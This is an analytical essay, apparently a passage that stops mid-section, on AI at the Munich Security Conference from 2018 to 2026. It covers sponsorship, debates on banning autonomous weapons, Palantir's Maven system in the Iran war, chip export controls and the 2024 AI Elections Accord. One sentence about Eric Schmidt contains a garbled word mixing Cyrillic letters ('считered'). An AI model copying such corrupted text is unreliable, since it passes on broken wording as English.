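# AI, military AI and technology security at the Munich Security Conference, 2018 to 2026

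## What the Munich Security Conference is and how a subject such as AI gets onto its programme

The Munich Security Conference (MSC) is a private meeting on international security, held every February in the Hotel Bayerischer Hof in Munich. Heads of government, ministers, generals, executives and academics attend by invitation. The German publisher Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist founded it in 1963. For its first decades it brought together a few dozen people from West Germany and allied states, who talked mostly about NATO and arms. After the Cold War it added guests from China, India and Brazil and covered a wider range of subjects. The organisers now define security broadly enough to include the economy, the climate and technology, according to the Austrian Parliament's background dossier *Die Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026), so AI falls within the conference's scope.

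Participants do not negotiate or adopt a closing document, so they leave without binding commitments. A minister can try out an idea that the rest of the cabinet has not yet accepted. The conference produces speeches, private conversations and occasionally a voluntary pledge, such as the AI Elections Accord that technology companies announced there in 2024. Binding rules on AI come from parliaments and treaty negotiations elsewhere.

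The 62nd conference, from 13 to 15 February 2026, was the largest so far. The Federal Foreign Office's *Munich Security Conference 2026* (2026) lists over 1,000 participants from more than 115 countries, including about 60 heads of state and government, and 270 side events. The Austrian dossier, dated two days earlier, gives lower figures of more than 450 senior participants and about 200 official side events. The two sources probably differ in whom they count as participants and which events they count as official. By either count, most of the weekend's events take place outside the main hall.

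### Who runs it and who pays

In December 2018, the retired German ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger set up the foundation that runs the conference. Its Foundation Council appoints the executive board and elects the chair, who sets the themes and decides whom to invite. The event is private, but the conference lists two government officials among the council's members: Thorsten Frei, head of the Federal Chancellery, and Florian Herrmann, head of Bavaria's State Chancellery.

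On 14 September 2026 the MSC announced that the council had unanimously chosen Helga Schmid and Jens Stoltenberg as co-chairs. They will be equal and unpaid, and will take over in time for the February 2027 conference, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Helga Schmid und Jens Stoltenberg übernehmen Co-Vorsitz der MSC*. Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general from 2014 to 2024, had been chairman-designate since October 2024, but his post as Norway's finance minister kept him from starting. Ischinger, who had led the conference from 2008 to 2022, filled in. Schmid is a German diplomat who used to head the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Russia belongs. She will be the first woman to chair the conference, and Stoltenberg will be the first non-German.

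The choice annoyed Moscow. Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's state investment fund and advises Vladimir Putin, wrote that the conference was cementing its position as a NATO fiefdom. Pedersen (2026), in *Stoltenbergs nye job vækker opsigt i Putins inderkreds*, also reports Ischinger's reply. He asked how the conference could become one by appointing Schmid, who had worked at an organisation where Russia's ambassador has a permanent seat. The organisers have not invited Russian officials since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so every Munich debate on military AI since then has taken place without the government of a major military power.

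The conference took in about €20.1 million in 2024 and spent about €19.8 million. In the financial year 2023/24, private companies supplied 79% of the budget, foundations and philanthropists 11%, and governments 9%. The main sponsors include Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, all of which have a commercial interest in how governments buy and regulate AI. To protect its independence, the MSC limits each funder to 8% of the budget, or about €1.6 million on the 2024 figures. This keeps any one company from dominating, but it doesn't limit the combined influence of an industry whose members each stay under 8%.

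### The ways in

The MSC's own staff put together the main programme, so a subject reaches the main stage when they and the chair want it there. In 2026 they gave global competition over AI a place on the first day. An Advisory Council advises them on the conference's themes and on developing its partnerships. Its members include the chief executive of the insurer Allianz, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Advisory Council* page.

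Side events are easier to get into. A ministry, think tank or company applies to host one, and if the MSC agrees, the host largely chooses the subject. The German Foreign Office devoted some of its side events in 2026 to AI and other key technologies. The MSC also co-hosts some side events, including its Innovation Night, which it runs with the Cyber Innovation Hub of the German armed forces. According to the MSC, Innovation Night took place every year from 2018 to 2023. The speakers listed in *MSC Innovation Night 2024* included Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, a NATO assistant secretary general and the head of the defence business at Boston Consulting Group.

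Technology firms gained another way into the conference in February 2026, when the MSC and UnternehmerTUM, a Munich centre for start-ups, opened a Startup Hub. UnternehmerTUM's *MSC Startup Hub* (2026) says the hub is meant to bring young companies together with security officials. The hub, since renamed, is by invitation only. In UnternehmerTUM's *MSC Frontier Tech Hub*, the MSC's chief executive, Benedikt Franke, gives as the reason for it that security technology, which once moved from government programmes to the market, now increasingly moves the other way. If he is right, a security conference has to invite the people who build new technology in order to keep up with it.

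Between its annual February conferences, the MSC handles AI under its Technology Program, one of the five areas into which it divides its work. The Munich Security Conference's *Technology* page gives the program's remit as the regulation, governance and use of technology, and lists semiconductor supply, new arms races and a trustworthy information environment among the problems. The Security Innovation Board, which is attached to the program, is meant to connect technologists with politicians and security officials. Christian Bruch, chief executive of the turbine maker Siemens Energy, co-chaired the board in 2023 and 2024. Its members have included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and André Loesekrug-Pietri, chairman of a European initiative for disruptive technology. The Munich Security Conference's *MSC Innovation Night 2023* lists Kaljulaid as a speaker, and IE University's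 *Discussing Deep Tech for Defense in Europe* describes a 2025 discussion in which Loesekrug-Pietri took part.

The MSC also publishes the Munich Security Report, which it presents in Berlin shortly before each conference and which frames the weekend's discussions. The report includes the Munich Security Index, a survey of how seriously people in several countries take a list of risks. Shorter briefs and analyses appear during the year. "AI-pocalypse Now?" by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler (October 2024), for example, covers disinformation and that year's elections. A subject can get onto the programme without a chapter in the report. AI did so in 2026, when the report's four thematic chapters covered Europe, the Indo-Pacific, trade and development aid.

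### What an outsider can see

How much of this becomes public depends on the format. Many of the smaller meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there.

| Format | Size | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage | The conference hall | The MSC streams most of it |
| Side events | 270 in 2026 | Varies; many are by invitation |
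| Munich Leaders Meetings | Up to 80 people | Off the record or Chatham House Rule |
| Summits | Up to 100 people | On the record or Chatham House Rule |
| Roundtables | Up to 35 people | Chatham House Rule or off the record |
| Conversations | Up to 40 people | Usually Chatham House Rule, a few open |
| Strategy retreats | 30 to 50 people | Closed |
| Reports and briefs | | Full text |

AI also comes up in the conference's closed meetings. Participants discussed AI regulation at a roundtable in Brussels on 16 October 2024, and cooperation on AI between Europe and the Middle East at a Leaders Meeting in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia, in 2025. Outsiders can find out the topics of these meetings, but not which official argued for what.

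Most reporters wear a yellow badge and may enter the hotel only with an escort. The Dial's *Arms Race in Munich* (2025) reports that many participants were willing to talk, but that press staff had instructions to discourage it. A history of AI at the conference therefore mostly covers what was said on stage and what the conference published. If a defence minister changed position on autonomous weapons in a private conversation, there is probably no record of it.

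### Sponsors, knowledge partners and McKinsey

Sponsorship gives companies access to the conference. *Das Band zur Macht* (Schweppe, 2026), an investigation for the weekly *Die Zeit*, reports what current and former sponsors said anonymously about their payments. One put the sum at six figures and another at seven, and a third said there was no point in turning up with less than €200,000. The MSC names its sponsors but does not comment on sums, and it insists that nobody can simply buy a badge. Companies sign a confidential cooperation agreement that admits them to roundtables and dinners. Sponsors can also rent converted hotel suites, where they meet senior participants in 25-minute slots. On the provisional list for 2026, the software company SAP had six badges and Deutsche Bank five. The arms makers Lockheed Martin and MBDA had between three and five each, as did Helsing, a German company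 that builds AI for weapons.

Hans-Peter Schwintowski, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, told Schweppe that companies which buy their way in may profit from the conference quite differently from the general public. Politicians reply that the meeting is useful to diplomacy and that there are plenty of free ways to reach a member of parliament. That is true, though few of those ways offer several ministers in one afternoon. (*Die Zeit* is hardly a distant observer here; it hosted three side events itself.)

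Partners can contribute to the conference's content as well as get access to politicians. Knowledge partners, usually consultancies, supply research for the MSC's publications and events. Boston Consulting Group worked with the MSC on a study of defence innovation, then co-hosted a dinner in 2023 where guests discussed it. PwC says it contributed to debates within the official programme in 2026.

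McKinsey, the American management consultancy, matters most for AI. According to the Munich Security Conference's *McKinsey & Company* page, the firm has worked with the MSC since 2013 on publications and roundtables about the future of European defence. The Hertie School's *Report presentation and discussion* (2017) covers one result, a joint report on how Europe should spend its defence budgets. McKinsey, which sells advice on technology, also wrote the AI pages of the 2019 Munich Security Report, which was meant to be the starting point for ministers' discussion of technology.

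The MSC's usual reply to criticism of its backers is that sponsors have no influence on the content of the programme. In February 2022 the news outlet Politico asked it about possible conflicts of interest and about Agora Strategy Group, a consultancy that Ischinger had helped to found in 2015. In *Answers by the MSC in response to the questions received from POLITICO*, the organisers said that the two bodies had no operational or structural connection and that Ischinger led the conference without a salary, though with a monthly expense allowance. They added that he occasionally advised Agora for a fee. The reply mentions McKinsey only in a list of supporters, which is followed by an assurance that a detailed memorandum of understanding regulates the services and benefits of every partnership.

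The denial concerns the programme, but McKinsey's best-documented contributions are to publications. The Austrian Parliament dossier, citing an encyclopedia article by Tobias Greiff, also says that the interests of partners and participants limit the chair's say over the agenda, which is hard to reconcile with partners having no influence at all. Still, none of this shows that McKinsey picks panels or speakers. The partnership agreements might settle the question, but the MSC does not disclose what its sponsorship contracts contain.

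### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

Much of the Munich debate on AI since 2018 has been about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A cruise missile that steers itself to coordinates chosen by an officer does not qualify, because it does not select its own target.

People in this debate describe human control in terms of a "loop", the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of an American Reaper drone may be thousands of kilometres away, but the drone fires a missile only when they release it. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects an incoming missile and opens fire, but a sailor can order it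 to hold. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes any part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, a Cold War design, waited in deep water and launched a torpedo when its sensors recognised the sound of a submarine.

The middle position, "on the loop", raises the most problems. A sailor with only a few seconds to overrule a gun has less control than the phrase suggests. The Phalanx also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since it needs no further human action to fire. Anyone proposing to ban autonomous weapons has to say whether the ban would cover the defensive guns that navies have relied on for decades.

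## 2018 to 2020: from a ban on autonomous weapons to rivalry over technology

In February 2016 the conference held a late-night session with the title "The Future of Warfare: Race with the Machines". Espen Barth Eide, a former foreign minister of Norway, imagined a weapon that combined satellite guidance, facial recognition and AI, and that its owner could program like a hired killer. Kenneth Roth, who then ran Human Rights Watch, explained why military planners would want one: it would never get tired or scared. James Stavridis, a retired American admiral and former NATO commander, predicted that the genie would come out of the bottle. In HeraldNet's *Worrying future of cyber weapons and security* (2016), the columnist David Ignatius added that a century earlier many people had thought submarines terrifying and unethical. (It is a discouraging example. The naval powers agreed on rules for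 submarine attacks on merchant ships in 1936 and broke them within a few years.)

### The public event of 15 February 2018

Two years later the MSC held a public event devoted to the subject, the day before the main programme began. The audience was mostly young. Ischinger and the journalist David Sanger opened the evening by questioning Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship in 2017. They had settled the questions in advance, and the robot played back scripted answers. The script included a joke about lederhosen and a compliment on a general's uniform, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Munich Security Conference* (2018).

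Mary Wareham coordinated that campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and reluctantly shared the stage with Sophia. In an article after the event, Wareham (2018) objected that show robots make people overestimate what machines understand. The campaign had also avoided pictures of humanoid weapons because they lead people to confuse science fiction with what armies are building. Audience members' comments to Euronews supported her concern. They worried about both robot soldiers and armed drones that fly themselves, but only the drones were close to anything that armies had.

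Kersti Kaljulaid, then president of Estonia, approached AI through the subject of cyberattacks, which had hit her country's parliament, banks and news sites in 2007. According to Jill Aitoro of Defense News, Kaljulaid argued that armed forces would want to let some systems decide for themselves when to react. Governments would then have a duty to set standards, including reporting requirements and a way to shut down a system that becomes a threat. Those standards would require some agreement on which uses are acceptable in combat. If a state went beyond the standards, others would need a right to intervene, which would require a right to inspect, as with nuclear weapons.

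Inspection is the weak part of the plan. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a drone may look the same whether or not a person has to approve each shot, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Kaljulaid told Euronews that states' capacity to agree on rules for technology was extremely low, and that they had made no progress even on cyber issues. Yet on another panel she said that the UN General Assembly should vote on "banning artificial intelligence for military purposes". Taken literally, that would ban even software that schedules lorry repairs, and it is hard to reconcile with her premise that armies will let some systems decide for themselves.

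Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general until 2014, discussed weapons with humans in, on or out of the loop. He made a narrower proposal, a legally binding treaty against producing and using autonomous weapons. He feared that these weapons would make the world less stable, because a state could send swarms of them against another country and they would never tire or get bored. In 2016, Roth had listed much the same qualities as reasons the weapons would appeal to buyers.

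A treaty does little to restrain states that don't join it, and Rasmussen expected Russia and China to use AI for provocations short of open war. He argued that democracies should lead, since "the bad guys" would otherwise fill the gap. He had left office and could speak freely, while Rose Gottemoeller, NATO's serving deputy secretary general, was more guarded at the same conference. She said the alliance had to understand whether new technologies would become threats or useful military tools, and she welcomed the idea of a NATO research agency modelled on the Pentagon's DARPA.

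Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, head of Germany's cyber command, said that Germany had a very clear position and did not intend to procure fully autonomous weapons. His statement made the news, and some commentators took it to mean that Germany now supported a ban.

Wareham did not, and her campaign kept Germany off its list of 22 countries that had endorsed a ban. She argued that saying a country does not intend to buy a weapon is different from working towards a treaty that forbids it. She also said it was unclear what Germany meant by "fully autonomous", and in particular how much human control it required. Both objections are sound. A procurement policy binds only the country that has it, and only until a government changes it. And a government that reserves "fully autonomous" for some very advanced future machine can renounce that machine and still buy any less advanced one.

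Her case for a ban was moral. She argued that a machine has no compassion or human judgement, so it should never decide to take a life, and that no technical improvement can change this. Better machines therefore do not weaken her argument, as they would one based on the errors machines make. But her argument is also less likely to persuade a general who believes that a machine would kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would.

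Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on a panel about technology and democracy that AI made too many mistakes for life-critical decisions. Defense News reported that he считered it useful as an adviser but would not put it "in charge of command and control". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he did not express support for binding rules. His objection was to the technology of 2018, and it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Schmidt was also impatient with talk of machines that turn on their makers. He put such "movie-inspired death scenarios" one to two decades away and said humans would remain in charge of AI "for the rest of time". He was more worried about China, which had a national AI programme and would train hundreds of thousands of engineers, while neither the United States nor Europe had anything comparable.

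### The forecasts and the Iran war

Kaljulaid also forecast a 50 percent chance that an AI system capable of launching a lethal attack would exist by the middle of the century. The forecast is difficult to score because "launching" is ambiguous. If it means that a machine picks its own target and fires after someone has sent it out, the forecast has come true decades early. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to build.

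It is less certain how much armies use them. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few instances but not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's correspondent wrote that humans remain in control for now, if only very remotely. None of this reporting describes a machine that starts an attack without anyone having sent it, which may be what Kaljulaid meant.

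Schmidt's forecast of "one to two decades" points to 2028 to 2038, so it is too early to judge. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has already tested his advice about command and control.

American forces there used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to Brian Hudson's commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked at once, so we cannot infer from this rate how long any one officer had to check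 a target.

Maven is decision support. The software makes proposals and people decide. Schmidt approved of that advisory role, but Maven sits inside the kind of command system he wanted to keep AI out of. The Iran war raises a problem that the 2018 speakers hardly touched, which is how meaningful human approval is when proposals come this fast. Because people still make the decisions, the war is not evidence that autonomous weapons have arrived. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did its job and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

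The worst known case is the American strike on a school in Minab, which killed 157 people by a UN mission's count. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry.

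If Petraeus is right, there was a human in the loop at Minab, and Rasmussen's ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike. Wareham's demand that the law require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks might have covered it, since one can argue that hurried approval of a computer's proposal is not meaningful control. But such a treaty would have to specify how much time and information an officer needs before approving a strike, which would make it much harder to write than a ban on machines that fire by themselves.

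### Where the treaty stands

In 2018 about 90 countries were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Wareham complained that the talks aimed too low and moved too slowly. The talks were still going on in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so.

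The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Russia used this to prevent formal negotiations for the whole week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the diplomats settled for a compromise in which they will "elaborate" an instrument and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

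The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Her assessment is generous, because after more than a decade of talks, states have agreed to write a text by 2028 but not on whether it will be binding.

The week also showed that Wareham had been right to leave Germany off her list, as German diplomats backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. In 2018 some people had also counted Britain as a wholehearted supporter of a ban, but two EU diplomats named it among the countries that resisted binding rules. Neither government had previously promised a treaty.

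### McKinsey's AI pages in the 2019 report

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2019* (2019), published before that year's conference, gave AI a page of text and a page of charts. AI was the last of its four "issues", after armament, trade and organised crime. The report labels the text as McKinsey's work, and McKinsey also supplied all three charts, one of them from its own survey of executives. The report carries a general disclaimer that the MSC does not endorse every line of analysis.

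McKinsey began by reporting that investors had put more than $50 billion into AI-related companies in 2018, twice as much as in 2017. According to an endnote, the data cover mergers, takeovers and sales of existing shares as well as venture capital, so part of the "investment" is companies changing hands and does not fund new research. McKinsey also left out the largest deal of 2017, the $15.3 billion takeover of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Including it would bring the 2017 total to around $40 billion and reduce the increase in 2018 to roughly a third, though there is a case for excluding such an outlier.

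McKinsey wrote that nearly 40 percent of the tasks that uniformed active-duty personnel perform in the US armed forces could be automated, "equating to roughly 500,000 jobs". It attributed the estimate to "one analysis", which the endnotes identify as a chapter by John Dowdy and Chandru Krishnamurthy in a volume from the Aspen Institute, an American think tank.

A share of tasks does not convert directly into a number of jobs. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and 40 percent of that is a little over 500,000, so the second figure looks like the first multiplied by the headcount. That calculation would work if automation removed whole jobs. But if software takes over two-fifths of a helicopter mechanic's work, such as paperwork and ordering parts, the army still needs a mechanic for the rest. It might manage with fewer mechanics, or it might have the same number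 repair more helicopters. The estimate also covers only what could be automated and gives no date, so no later figure can prove it wrong.

McKinsey argued that arms control for AI should concentrate on "specific problematic use cases" and seek universal rules for them, such as requiring human involvement in the most critical applications. It reasoned that traditional arms control covers hardware that inspectors can see and count, while AI is mostly software with both civilian and military uses, so it will probably spread everywhere. States are also unlikely to condemn all military uses, which range from recruiting to fully autonomous weapons.

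This is a good answer to Kaljulaid's proposal to ban all military AI, but not to Wareham, who already wanted to prohibit only one specific use. The text is also imprecise where her campaign wanted precision. McKinsey listed a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and meaningful human control as examples of human involvement, as if they were interchangeable. But a rule that requires a human in the loop would forbid the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, while a rule that accepts a human on the loop would allow it.

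McKinsey expected AI to be both a response to the increasing pace of armed conflict and a cause of it, which is a fair description of the first day of the Iran war.

In 2018 the question at the public event had been what machines should be allowed to do. McKinsey's page opened with investment and which countries would lead, and discussed limits only in its last paragraph. Wareham had already warned in 2018 against hyping AI development in China, Russia and the United States as an arms race, because the hype could influence those governments' decisions about autonomous weapons.

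### 5G, nuclear stability and Huawei

By February 2019 rivalry over technology had become the main topic. The conference had a panel on "The Coming Role of Artificial Intelligence in Global Affairs", but much of the discussion of technology was about 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. The Trump administration was pressing its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese market leader in network equipment, out of their 5G networks. It feared that the Chinese military would use the networks to collect sensitive data. Huawei denied building in secret access for the state, but Rubin (2019), in *From Munich Security Conference*, thought the line between companies and government in China was too blurred for the denial to resolve much of the concern.

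Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the United States should treat the technology race with China as "a Sputnik moment". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Congress greatly increased spending on education and research. Microsoft stood to gain from public money for computing research, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong. Rubin, a columnist for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, doubted that a similar increase would follow, since Washington's response so far had been mainly rhetorical. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, complained that every Western country was dealing with cyber threats on its own.

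Arms control stayed on the programme but moved to smaller sessions. At the 2020 conference, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Stability". Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, because the other side could always strike back. According to SIPRI, AI was already influencing deterrence between nuclear-armed states. A weaker state may hope that AI will make up for its smaller arsenal, and a stronger one may use it to reinforce its dominance and act more provocatively. AI can also increase transparency and lower the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons.

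The two effects are hard to separate because the same capability can produce both. If a program became very good at spotting mobile missile launchers in satellite images, inspectors could use it to check that a state is keeping to an agreed limit, but a military could also use it to find and destroy the launchers before they fire. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to fire early. SIPRI's short summary does not record which effect the participants expected to prevail, or who they were apart from the two SIPRI directors who chaired.

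The Huawei dispute, by contrast, took place in public. In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network. In Munich the next month, Mark Esper, the US defence secretary, warned that Chinese equipment would expose allies to espionage and disruption. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, agreed with the Trump administration about Huawei despite opposing it on most other issues. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, asked her from the audience whether democracy was so fragile that one technology company could threaten it.

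The question did not address the practical worry. A network's supplier also maintains it and updates its software for years, so a government with power over the supplier could gain a way in later, even if the equipment is clean when delivered. The British replied that engineers could contain this risk by keeping Huawei out of the core of the network and testing what it supplied. Neither side persuaded the other that weekend. Britain changed course in July 2020, when it ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027. Ministers said this was because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British engineers could not vouch for the replacements.

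## 2021 to 2024: rules for technology and the companies' pledge on election deepfakes

The pandemic moved the 2021 conference online, and Joe Biden, a month into his presidency, addressed it from the White House. He spoke mostly about alliances, the virus and the climate. AI appears once in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden at the 2021 Virtual Munich Security Conference* (2021), in a list with cyberspace and biotechnology. Biden said "we must shape the rules" for technology so that it would lift people up and not pin them down.

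Biden did not say which rules he meant or who would negotiate them. He made the remark right after complaining about China's economic abuses, so he was treating rules for AI as part of the competition with China. The Trump administration had treated Huawei's network equipment in much the same way, though Biden wanted to write the rules with Europe.

European speakers also had domestic reasons for regulation. At the 2023 conference, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that people don't see most intrusions into their rights online because they don't know that somebody is selling their data. Public concern about AI and enemy disinformation also rose steeply in the 2024 edition of the Munich Security Index, which has been part of the yearly report since 2021.

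After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, makers of defence software could cite the war as an example of their products' use. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, said in California in early 2023 that his company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" (Dastin, 2023). This was Karp's own assessment of a company that sells such software. Two weeks later, he told an intergovernmental summit on military AI in The Hague that choosing and using the right technology would decide what happens on the battlefield. Sterling and van den Berg reported him as saying that China and Russia completely understood this and that the West still had to. Most of the 50 countries at the summit were expected to endorse a statement of principles. The Munich conference, which does not adopt such statements, opened the day after the summit closed.

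### The 2024 report on chips and AI

The 2024 Munich Security Report, *Lose-Lose?* (Bunde, Eisentraut and Schütte, 2024), argued that governments were focusing less on whether cooperation makes everyone better off and more on who gains most from it. A state that thinks this way may accept a loss as long as its rival loses more. Jintro Pauly applied the idea to technology in the chapter "Technology: Disconnecting the Gordian Node".

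Pauly first described how the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had, since 2019, increasingly restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions were meant to keep China from using AI and supercomputers to improve its armed forces. They affect China because so few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines and software needed to produce them. For the most advanced chips of 2023, the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the finest circuits, American companies supplied all the design software, and Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC manufactured all the chips. China produced 80 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need, and had 28 percent of the plants that assemble, test and package chips.

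Each side can therefore hurt the other, though not equally. Other countries can extract gallium if they accept the cost, the delay and the environmental damage. Replacing ASML would be much harder. China's largest chipmaker had produced fairly advanced chips without the restricted machines, but by an inefficient method that prints a layer in several passes.

The United States had set aside $53 billion for its chip industry and the EU $43 billion. Pauly objected that new factories would not remove the other bottlenecks, and that subsidised supply chains would replace very efficient ones. A complete separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors was "hardly possible", so both countries would be paying for a separation they could not complete.

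Pauly found it unclear who was ahead in AI. Chinese institutions produced 40 percent of journal articles on AI in 2021 and American ones 10 percent. But investors funded 542 new AI companies in the United States in 2022, compared with 160 in China and 293 in the EU and Britain together. Neither figure measures how good anyone's AI models are. Pauly also expected the chip controls to slow China down. A year later, shortly before the next conference, the Chinese developer DeepSeek upended stock markets, according to Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025). Pauly's forecast may still be right, since DeepSeek might have got further with unrestricted chips, but the controls had plainly not stopped China from competing.

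Pauly worried most that governments intent on winning would neglect the risks. A chart showed recorded AI incidents and controversies rising from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021, although such a count will rise as more people use AI, even if the systems get no more dangerous. The chapter welcomed the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, which China, the EU and the United States all backed. It ended by calling for a balance between "unavoidable competition and indispensable cooperation", which few people would dispute but which gives governments little guidance on specific decisions, such as which chips to sell to China.

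### What the AI Elections Accord covers

Pauly listed realistic fake video among the risks. At the conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies responded to that risk by announcing the AI Elections Accord. Its text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that falsify the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote.

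The accord's definition leaves out written text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date or a fake news site full of AI-written articles. The accord also exempts models meant for research or mainly for business customers. It acknowledges that people can deceive voters with ordinary editing tools but makes no specific commitment about such "cheapfakes".

The companies made eight commitments, which ran "through 2024":

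| Commitment | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology that identifies AI content or certifies genuine content | When to attach labels; it need only work "toward" this |
| 2. Assess its models for election risks | The method, and whether to publish the results |
| 3. Seek to detect deceptive content on its platforms | Whether to use detection software or rely on users' reports |
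| 4. Seek to address what it detects "appropriately" | Whether to label, demote, remove or leave it |
| 5. Share best practice and explore ways to share tools and warning signals | Whether any sharing of tools follows |
| 6. Tell the public how it deals with such content | Whether to give any figures |
| 7. Keep talking to civil society and academics | Whom to talk to, and how often |
| 8. Support public awareness | The form and the budget |

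News reports highlighted the phrase "reasonable precautions", which comes from the first of seven general goals that precede the commitments. Under that goal, companies pursue "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" such precautions against the creation of deceptive content. Because of the "and/or", a company could meet the goal by funding research and deploying nothing. The text does not define "reasonable", and no one is appointed to decide what it requires, as a judge would in a negligence case.

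The signatories did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. Their commitments on detection and response apply only to material intended for public distribution on online platforms, which leaves out private messages and telephone calls. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Biden voice told them not to vote. Only the commitments for companies that make AI tools could have applied to those calls. The accord has no penalties, auditor or common measure of progress.

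### Who signed

Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) lists the first twenty companies to sign. The AI developers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X joined as platforms. The others were Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, and two smaller companies, Nota and Truepic.

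The MSC counted 23 signatories by May 2024 and later 25, before the total reached 27. Its web page on the pledge, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, shows that the seven newcomers were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. GitHub was probably the most useful addition, because developers share code for deepfake tools there. Microsoft owns both GitHub and LinkedIn, so it accounts for three of the 27. The image generator Midjourney, the messaging service Telegram and Elon Musk's AI company xAI are not on the list.

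Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok gathered in Munich for the announcement. The Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024) quotes seven company executives, along with several politicians:

- Dana Rao of Adobe
- Kent Walker of Google
- Christina Montgomery of IBM
- Nick Clegg of Meta
- Brad Smith of Microsoft
- Anna Makanju of OpenAI
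- Theo Bertram of TikTok

Most of them worked in law, privacy or public affairs, not engineering. Věra Jourová of the European Commission thanked the companies for their voluntary steps and said the Commission would still insist on full compliance with the law.

### One faked recording, from the tool to the platform

Two days before Slovakia's election in the autumn of 2023, an AI-generated recording circulated in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. The party lost, though nobody knows whether the fake affected the result. Suppose someone had tried the same thing a year later, with the accord in force, by cloning a candidate's voice with ElevenLabs and posting the clip on Facebook, TikTok and X.

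ElevenLabs had the first chance to stop it. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), the company says it forbids impersonating candidates and is expanding tools that block clones of "major candidates and other political figures". Those tools might not cover the leader of a mid-sized party in a small country. If the clip got through, ElevenLabs could trace it to an account with verified contact and billing details, close the account and in some cases tell the authorities. But these steps come after the damage is done, and a forger who runs a freely downloadable voice model on a laptop has no account to trace.

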